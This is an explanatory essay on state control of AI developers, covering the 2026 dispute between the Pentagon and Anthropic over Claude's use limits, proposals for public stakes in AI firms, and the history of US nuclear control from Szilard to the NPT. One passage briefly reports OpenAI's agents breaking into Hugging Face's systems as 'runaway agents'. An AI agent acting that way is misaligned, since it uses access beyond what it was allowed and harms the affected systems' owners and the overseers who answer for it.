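In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

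Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

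Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others began cutting off access.

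Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under Section 3252, which came out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on sensitive military systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In an internal memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

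Section 3252 gives the secretary much less power than Hegseth had claimed. It lets him exclude a supplier from certain national security systems, but it doesn't let him ban the supplier from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers accepted in court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

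Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on March 9. The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that the government had given the company no proper chance to respond, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

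The Washington case, under the 2018 law, had the opposite outcome. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

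The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

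The department has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the armed forces cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Elected officials also have a better claim than executives to decide how a country fights. These are good reasons to change suppliers, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. But they do not justify trying to drive away the old supplier's other customers.

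The government applied all this pressure to widen military use of AI, with the partial exception of the restriction on Fable 5, which was aimed at hacking. In his ultimatum, Hegseth told Anthropic to drop two limits, one of which the company defended on the ground that the technology was not safe enough. He did not ask it to train its models more carefully or protect their weights better. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the administration settled for a voluntary accord, though Trump did threaten penalties for rogue agents in an interview with TIME (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

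The dispute is evidence against the idea that the state leaves AI companies alone because it is too weak to confront them. Officials were willing to stretch two laws and threaten to use a third when they wanted something badly enough. But they did not get unrestricted use of Claude, and because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, we still don't know whether the act would have worked. The government would have had a fairly good argument, since dropping a contractual limit does not require a company to build anything new. An order to retrain a model would be much harder to defend.

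Even a threat that fails in court can change how companies behave. Anthropic told Reuters that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Its prospectus warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026) and that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). A smaller company might have given in on February 27. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

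### Soft nationalization

If seizing an AI company has serious drawbacks and pressure often works, the state may never need to own one. This is the idea behind soft nationalization, which the Cairo Review predicts will come in three stages. It predicts that outright nationalization will be a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs.

| Stage | What it would include | Position in December 2026 |
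|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory reporting, model tests, disclosure of large computing clusters | Voluntary at the federal level; some state reporting laws |
| Conditional permission | Government say over training runs, risky releases and who gets access | One temporary export restriction; no standing federal rule |
| Operational integration | Classified development, military dependence, priority access to chips and power | Agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
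| Hard nationalization | Seizure or state ownership | Proposals for public stakes |

The United States has not followed this order. It is further along with military integration than with permission, and it began integration before it had any lasting right to see how companies train their models. Integrating first risks making a government dependent on systems it does not understand.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push the government further:

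- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger;
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Mythos was an early version of the first, and OpenAI's runaway agents came close to the second because the trouble began in the company's own tests. Both led to more government involvement, but not to a takeover.

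Soft nationalization is a useful idea, but the term can be applied to almost any government involvement. Governments inspect banks and certify aircraft, and few people would call banks or aircraft makers nationalized. If every new reporting rule counts, a prediction of soft nationalization is almost certain to come true. A stricter test is whether the government decides what a company builds. By that test, American AI companies remain largely independent.

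In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that as officials became frightened, the few hundred most important researchers would move to a secure site and Congress would approve vast spending on chips and electricity. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defense contracts or a joint venture, rather than be seized by force.

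By December 2026, Aschenbrenner seemed to have predicted the mood in Washington better than what would follow. Mythos frightened officials roughly when he had said something would. But there was no merged laboratory or secure site, and the Department of War had spent most of the year trying to exclude a company that would be useful to such a project. A congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program in November 2024, but Congress has not created one. Trump launched the Genesis Mission a year later and also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it uses AI for scientific research and leaves the developers independent.

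His deadline has not passed. The legal and financial obstacles would matter less to a government that was frightened enough. The size of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not stop Congress from acting in 2008. If most members came to believe that a private company was months away from building something that could overthrow the government, they would probably find the money and the legal authority. His forecast depends mainly on whether they believe this in time.

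### Public stakes in AI companies

Politicians have been more interested in owning part of AI companies than in running them. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans, and have voting rights and board seats. Three days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "It would be a beautiful thing." The administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

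Sam Altman was privately suggesting a public stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. In July, the Financial Times reported that he was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In the interview that Stan describes, published around October 1, Trump was still undecided about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

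A stake this small would bring money but very little control. Even half the shares might not be enough. Because Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, the remaining shares carry only 49.9%. If those votes are spread evenly, a fund with half of the remaining shares would have:

0.5 × 49.9% ≈ 25% of the votes

Sanders's bill would need to override this structure to give the public real power. A simpler option would be a "golden share", which gives a government a veto over certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel in 2025, which lets it block certain plant closures, among other things. A golden share in an AI company could in principle cover training runs or releases, but neither Trump nor Altman seems to have proposed that.

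Ownership could also make the government less willing to restrain the companies. Five percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion is about $88 billion. If a safety rule cut the share price by a fifth, the public fund would lose about $17.5 billion on paper. Some of the companies are also losing a lot of money. Lichtenberg cites a report that OpenAI expected to lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and warns that a public stake could turn into a bailout. Shareholders don't have to cover a company's losses, but a government would find it hard to let a company fail after giving voters a share in it.

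Sanders's tax would also face a legal challenge. Companies would probably argue that it is really a seizure of property without compensation, since it would take half the stock of a few firms. Congress has wide powers to tax, so the companies might lose, but the case could take years.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has raised nationalization more directly. The Cairo Review quotes her draft AI bill as referring to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, and interprets this as early contingency planning. The wording links public ownership to the danger of the technology, whereas Trump and Altman have mostly talked about sharing the profits. It would not transfer any company to the state.

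Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading laboratories, and that he had been warning other technology executives about it for six months. He blamed companies that boast about replacing workers with AI. If he is right, job losses could lead to public ownership sooner than fear of catastrophe would.

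### Would state ownership make AI safer?

The best argument for state ownership is that it could end the race among American companies. A single public laboratory would have no shareholders and no domestic rivals, so it could delay a training run without losing customers to a competitor. The government could also guard the weights as it guards military secrets. Voters could hold the laboratory accountable by removing the president, whereas customers have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI.

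Critics worry most about giving so much power to the executive branch. Sacks opposed Sanders's plan because he thought it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with a social credit system like China's. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a separate company, and it could ask a court to protect it because private companies have a right to criticize the government. The managers of a state laboratory could resign, but they would have much less power to refuse. Congress could give the laboratory an independent board and ban certain uses, though presidents have often tried to bring independent agencies under their control.

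A state laboratory would probably also work more slowly, because it might lose researchers and would have to follow government rules on hiring and purchasing. People who want a slowdown would welcome this, so long as the delays did not also affect safety research. For people who mainly fear China, it is the strongest reason to leave the companies private.

A takeover could also make the race with China worse. Beijing would have good reason to treat a nationalized American laboratory as a weapons program and respond with one of its own. Foreign customers might turn to Chinese models. The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's power over American developers makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to people who fear sudden interference.

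A government that owned its country's AI laboratories could make firmer promises to a rival, because it could order every lab to stop. Today, an American president who agreed with Xi Jinping to limit training would still need Congress to pass a law, or the companies to agree. Licensing would solve that problem without state ownership, and private companies could still refuse some government requests.

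## How did governments come to control nuclear technology?

The United States controlled nuclear technology first through state ownership and later through licensing. Under a 1946 law, the federal government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that made it. From 1954, private companies could own power reactors with a license, but weapons stayed with the state. Nobody had planned this in 1939, when a few physicists were trying, mostly without success, to interest governments in the subject.

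Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both rely on a chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, strikes a uranium atom and splits it. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Engineers can keep the reaction steady to produce heat for a power station, but if it grows unchecked in a large enough lump of the right material, the material explodes. Materials that can sustain such a reaction are called fissile, and are mainly plutonium and uranium-235, a rare form of uranium.

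### A secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the chain reaction in London in September 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he did not want his idea to become public because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He applied for a patent in spring 1934. British law at the time allowed a patent to stay secret only if the inventor assigned it to the government. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent without paying Szilard for it and sealed it in 1936.

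Leo Szilard wanted scientists, rather than the state, to control his nuclear patents. In 1936 he told other physicists that he did not regard the patents as his property, and that disinterested scientists might use them to influence a dangerous development. He used the Admiralty mainly as a safe place to keep the document.

The first government to control a nuclear secret was guarding a patent for a machine that would not have worked. Szilard had no element that would sustain the reaction, and he had based much of the design on heavy types of neutron that nobody had found. When he asked for the patent back after the war, Perrin (1949), an official in Britain's atomic energy division, replied that it was probably invalid and of no interest to the government. Szilard himself had written to the Admiralty on December 21, 1938, to withdraw the patent, but he cancelled the request in January after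 learning that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

Szilard now tried to get physicists in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, thought this was unnecessary because a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". By Szilard's account, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

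In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn used a gram of radium to show that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Szilard had rented the radium with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. They held back their paper, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published a similar result that month, and Columbia then decided to publish too.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940, American scientists set up a committee to which journal editors could send papers they were unsure about publishing. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the US government released in August 1945, reports that the system was entirely voluntary and worked very well. The 1939 agreement had failed because one group in another country would not join. By the spring of 1940 there was a war in Europe, and the committee needed only American journals to cooperate.

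### Two slow years

American officials first heard of the military possibilities of nuclear fission in March 1939, when Fermi briefed the Navy, which asked him to keep it informed. In July, Szilard asked the Navy for research money and learned that it had almost no way to provide any.

Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, whose name would carry more weight, and drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Einstein signed on August 2. In it, Einstein warned that a single bomb carried by boat "might very well destroy the whole port" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and he called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action" (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*). He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep officials informed and to help raise money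 from private donors and industrial laboratories, but he did not ask the government to take over the research.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter on October 11. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, writes that Szilard and his friends saw the two-month wait as a sign that the president did not take the threat seriously. Roosevelt was in fact preoccupied with the war that had begun in Europe on September 1. He worried at first about funding, but agreed over breakfast the next day that the subject was worth exploring, and appointed a Committee on Uranium.

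Szilard had still not decided whether industry or government should develop the technology. On October 16, he asked Union Carbon and Carbide, a chemical company later known as Union Carbide, to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium. The company's research director said he was a gambling man but was not sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. He offered to sell Szilard the graphite instead. This was a sensible answer for a private company, because Szilard could not name any practical use for the result.

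The Committee on Uranium met five days later. By Szilard's account, the Army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, replied that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The officer then agreed to the funding. The Army and Navy split the $6,000 equally, but the money did not arrive until February 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940.

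Szilard eventually used publication as a threat. In February 1940, he sent a journal a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and Einstein told the White House that it would be published unless the government wanted it withheld. The committee met again as a result, but no large program followed. In June, the committee's chairman dissolved a panel of scientific advisers as soon as it had met. He feared a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and the reaction then failed. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* adds that the Army and Navy wanted foreign-born scientists kept off the committee, even though those scientists had done the most to start the work.

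By November 1941, a government research agency had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000. Smyth compares this with the several million dollars the agency had budgeted for one radar laboratory. Radar was already helping to win battles, whereas the uranium work might lead nowhere. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, and nobody had separated it in quantity. Many physicists assumed that a bomb would need far more uranium than an aircraft could carry. Officials could therefore believe that Szilard might be right and still think radar was a better use of money.

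### What ended the delay

In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could be small. The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check whether such a bomb was feasible. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb was practicable. It estimated that about 25 pounds of active material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's largest chemical company, thought a plant could produce enough material for one bomb by late 1943.

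The MAUD Committee's report also gave a reason to go ahead with a bomb that did not depend on Germany. Even if the war ended first, the committee reasoned, no nation would risk being without so decisive a weapon unless there was complete disarmament.

The British company ICI offered to develop nuclear power as a business. Ministers kept the work under government control, but put an ICI manager, Wallace Akers, in charge of it.

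A draft of the report reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, in July 1941. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence partly to the reputation of the scientists behind it, whom both Bush and Roosevelt trusted. On October 9, Bush described the British findings to the president. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without further permission. He also limited policy decisions to himself and five others, including Bush, the vice president and the secretary of war.

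An American review confirmed the main British conclusions in November and put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million. Bush announced an enlarged program just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7. Roosevelt approved the November report with a handwritten "OK" dated January 19, 1942. After that, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the program was short of time rather than money, whereas before it had "too little money and no deadlines".

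The order of events suggests that the MAUD report changed officials' minds and that the war made the money available. Bush decided to expand the work before the United States was at war. Until 1941, he had lacked a credible estimate of the bomb's size, cost and delivery date, none of which Einstein's letter had contained. War alone was not enough. Germany, where fission was discovered, was at war from 1939 but was little closer to a bomb in 1945 than at the start. Britain had the best plan but could not spare the resources to carry it out.

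### A state project that companies ran

*The Manhattan Project* describes how the bomb project grew through a series of smaller commitments that made the president's final approval on December 28, 1942, all but inevitable. The Army took over construction in the summer of 1942 and nearly everything else by the end of the year. General Leslie Groves ran the project from an office called the Manhattan Engineer District.

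In December 1942, planners expected the project to cost about $400 million and admitted they knew very little about Germany's progress. By the end of the war, it had cost about $2 billion, more than 6,000 times the combined cost of all the uranium projects approved by November 1941. At its peak it employed well over 100,000 people. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

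The government owned the land, the plants and everything they produced. But the Army did not know how to run huge chemical works, so it hired companies that did. DuPont designed, built and operated the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium. Union Carbide operated a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235 by forcing a uranium gas through barriers with very fine pores. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

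DuPont accepted its contract for Hanford reluctantly. It had made large profits from explosives in the First World War, and a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had made "merchants of death" a common insult. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave the government any patents, and asked to leave after the war. In return, the government agreed to cover its losses. DuPont therefore had no stake in the technology when it left in 1946 and General Electric replaced it.

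Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge until 1984. Most American nuclear weapons laboratories and factories still use this model, in which the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff.

The state also tried to control the raw material. In 1944, the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could, chiefly from the Belgian Congo. Groves hoped this would keep other countries from building a bomb for many years, but he underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find in its own territory and in Eastern Europe.

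### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The wartime project had no permanent legal basis, so Congress had to decide who would control it in peacetime. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had prepared. The May-Johnson bill would have given sweeping powers over nuclear research to a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. Garisto notes that people who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

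Groves and Bush told Congress that only government control could prevent misuse, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Few people disagreed, and the debate was over which part of the government should have control and how much freedom scientists would keep. Many of the younger scientists who had built the bomb thought the bill gave the Army too much power and would make ordinary research dangerous for researchers. They set up offices in Washington and lobbied against it, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support.

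In December, Senator Brien McMahon proposed a commission of full-time civilians instead. *The Manhattan Project* reports that Groves opposed the bill because its security provisions were weak and it gave the military only a small role. In February 1946, while senators were still considering the bill, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained nuclear secrets. Senators then made the secrecy rules much harsher and added a committee through which the military could advise the commission and object to its decisions. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1.

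The scientists got civilian control but lost much of the openness they had wanted. The final act allowed up to 20 years in prison for disclosing secrets to help a foreign country, and the death penalty if the offender intended to injure the United States. The maximum penalty in the rejected bill had been 10 years in prison.

The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It gave the commission control over nuclear technology in three main ways:

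- The commission owned all fissile material in the country. A company that produced any would have to hand it over for compensation.
- It owned the plants that made this material in significant quantities, though it could hire contractors to operate them.
- It controlled information through a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power.

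A military document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Nuclear information became restricted data automatically and stayed restricted until the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a broad reading of the law, a private scientist who worked out a bomb design alone could not publish it.

The government tested this rule in court in 1979, when it obtained an order to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule violated freedom of the press.

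State ownership met little resistance in 1946, largely because there was almost no private industry to take over. The government had paid for the plants and already owned the bombs, and DuPont was eager to leave. Companies lost only the chance to build a nuclear business. Voters had also seen what the technology did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the two bombs killed well over 100,000 people. Other countries made similar choices. France created a state atomic energy agency in October 1945, Britain passed its own act in 1946, and the Soviet Union already owned all its industry.

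Civilian control at first included physical possession of the weapons. Under Truman, the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile, for fear that the armed forces might use the bombs too soon. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military took custody of nearly all of it. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that custody is not permission to use the weapons. The act let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but did not specify who could order their use.

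### Private reactors under license

By 1953, secrecy no longer protected an American monopoly. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and both were working on nuclear power stations. American companies wanted a share of the nuclear power business, but the law kept them out. Republicans had just won the White House and Congress, and many of them disliked a state monopoly in electricity. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of the atom, a policy known as Atoms for Peace.

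The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private firms to build, own and operate reactors under license. A company first needed a construction permit, then an operating license that could last up to 40 years. The AEC could set conditions, inspect the plant and withdraw the license. It could not license a reactor that a foreign company owned or controlled. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could take back the fuel or order a reactor to run, with compensation for the owner. The Act still banned private possession of nuclear weapons.

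Even then, companies did not own the uranium inside their reactors. They leased it from the government until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

| Period in the United States | Fissile material | Reactors | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1946 | Army | Government-owned, run by contractors | Army |
| 1947–1954 | AEC | Almost all government-owned | AEC, on the president's orders |
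| 1954–1964 | Government, which leased it to companies | Private ownership under license | Government, increasingly in military custody |
| After 1964 | Private ownership under license | Private ownership under license | Government |

Permission alone did not create an industry, because coal was cheap, reactors were expensive, and nobody knew how to insure one. The AEC paid for research and waived fuel charges for early plants. Some Democrats thought the companies were too slow and proposed in 1956 that the government build large reactors itself, but the House rejected the bill.

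Insurance was the hardest problem. In March 1957, an AEC study estimated that if a large reactor near a city released much of its radioactive material, the worst case would be 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries, and $7 billion in property damage. The study described such an accident as extremely unlikely. But private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers told Congress that they would not risk their companies by covering the rest themselves.

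Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. An operator had to buy as much insurance as the market offered, and the government promised to pay up to another $500 million. Beyond that total of $560 million, nobody had to pay. Victims of the worst accident in the study could therefore have recovered only

$560 million / $7 billion = 8%

of their property losses, unless Congress voted more money afterwards.

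The act's supporters pointed out that without it victims might get even less, since a bankrupt utility could not pay $7 billion. Critics called it a subsidy that hid the true cost of nuclear power and weakened the incentive to make reactors safe. The act did guarantee some compensation, but it also moved most of the risk from the companies to taxpayers and people who lived nearby. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, while insurers gained experience, but has repeatedly extended it. Starting in 1975, however, Congress gradually shifted the second layer of cover from taxpayers to reactor operators.

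### A regulator that promoted its industry

The 1954 act required the AEC to encourage nuclear power and also to protect the public from it. If the commission refused a license on safety grounds, it slowed the industry it was supposed to encourage. It also made the material for nuclear weapons.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956, a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the design was safe at that site. The commission withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit, reasoning that it could settle the safety questions before the reactor ran. Labor unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission, seven to two. In October 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of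 coolant. The accident released no significant radiation outside the plant.

In 1971, a federal appeals court found that the AEC was barely considering environmental damage when it licensed reactors, and wrote that its approach "makes a mockery" of the law. In hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's own experts testified that emergency cooling systems might not work as its rules assumed. Critics accused the AEC of playing down such doubts to keep construction moving.

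Much of the bias that critics called capture came from the law itself, which required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote reactors as well as regulate them. The AEC had been running nuclear technology for years before private reactors existed, and in the 1950s it had to persuade companies to enter the business. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, usually pressed it to move faster. Replacing the commissioners would have helped only so much while the law gave them two conflicting jobs.

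The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two agencies. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while research and weapons production moved to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress made the change partly for safety and partly because, after the oil embargo of 1973, it wanted one agency for research on all kinds of energy.

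The new regulator inherited the old one's staff and much of its outlook. The reorganization had removed the legal conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power, but after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation.

### International control

A national law could not stop other countries from building bombs. Szilard saw this before the first one exploded, and in March 1945 he wrote a memorandum arguing that the United States was so vulnerable to atomic attack that it must seek international control. Roosevelt died before Szilard could reach him. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* records that he then had a bad meeting with James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state.

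The Truman administration took up the idea after the war. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, released a plan written by a board of advisers. David Lilienthal, who had run the public Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and industry executives. The board rejected a treaty that only banned atomic weapons and relied on inspectors to catch cheating. Producing nuclear power and building a bomb require mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant.

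The board proposed instead that an international authority own the dangerous activities, including uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material. Nations and companies could still do research and use small or less dangerous reactors. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* praised the plan for leaving "as much freedom as possible" outside the areas that threatened international security. If no country could lawfully run its own enrichment plant, an inspector who found one would not need to guess its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert other countries before it had built many weapons, and the plants elsewhere would remain outside its control.

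Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Baruch kept international ownership but added guaranteed punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own program while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly with no way to check whether Soviet factories were making weapons.

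The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks went on for years without agreement.

Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's changes, especially the one on the veto. It also did not help that, during the negotiations, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific and passed a law that forbade sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. He would probably have rejected any plan that left the Soviet Union without a bomb and put foreign inspectors in its factories. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949, the United States no longer had a monopoly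 to bargain with.

In 1957, governments settled for an agency with limited powers when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna. The agency grew out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not turn civilian material into weapons, a double mission rather like that of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It does not own the world's mines or enrichment plants, and it cannot license a reactor or shut one down.

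The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, work much like an audit. A government declares how much fissile material it has and where. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras, and compare what they find with the records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much in time for other governments to react. At first, safeguards covered only the plants and materials that a government had agreed to place under them.

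The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made international controls on nuclear technology much broader. It recognized the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

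President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of 2025, nine did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number down, along with American and Soviet promises to defend their allies and the high cost of a weapons program. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

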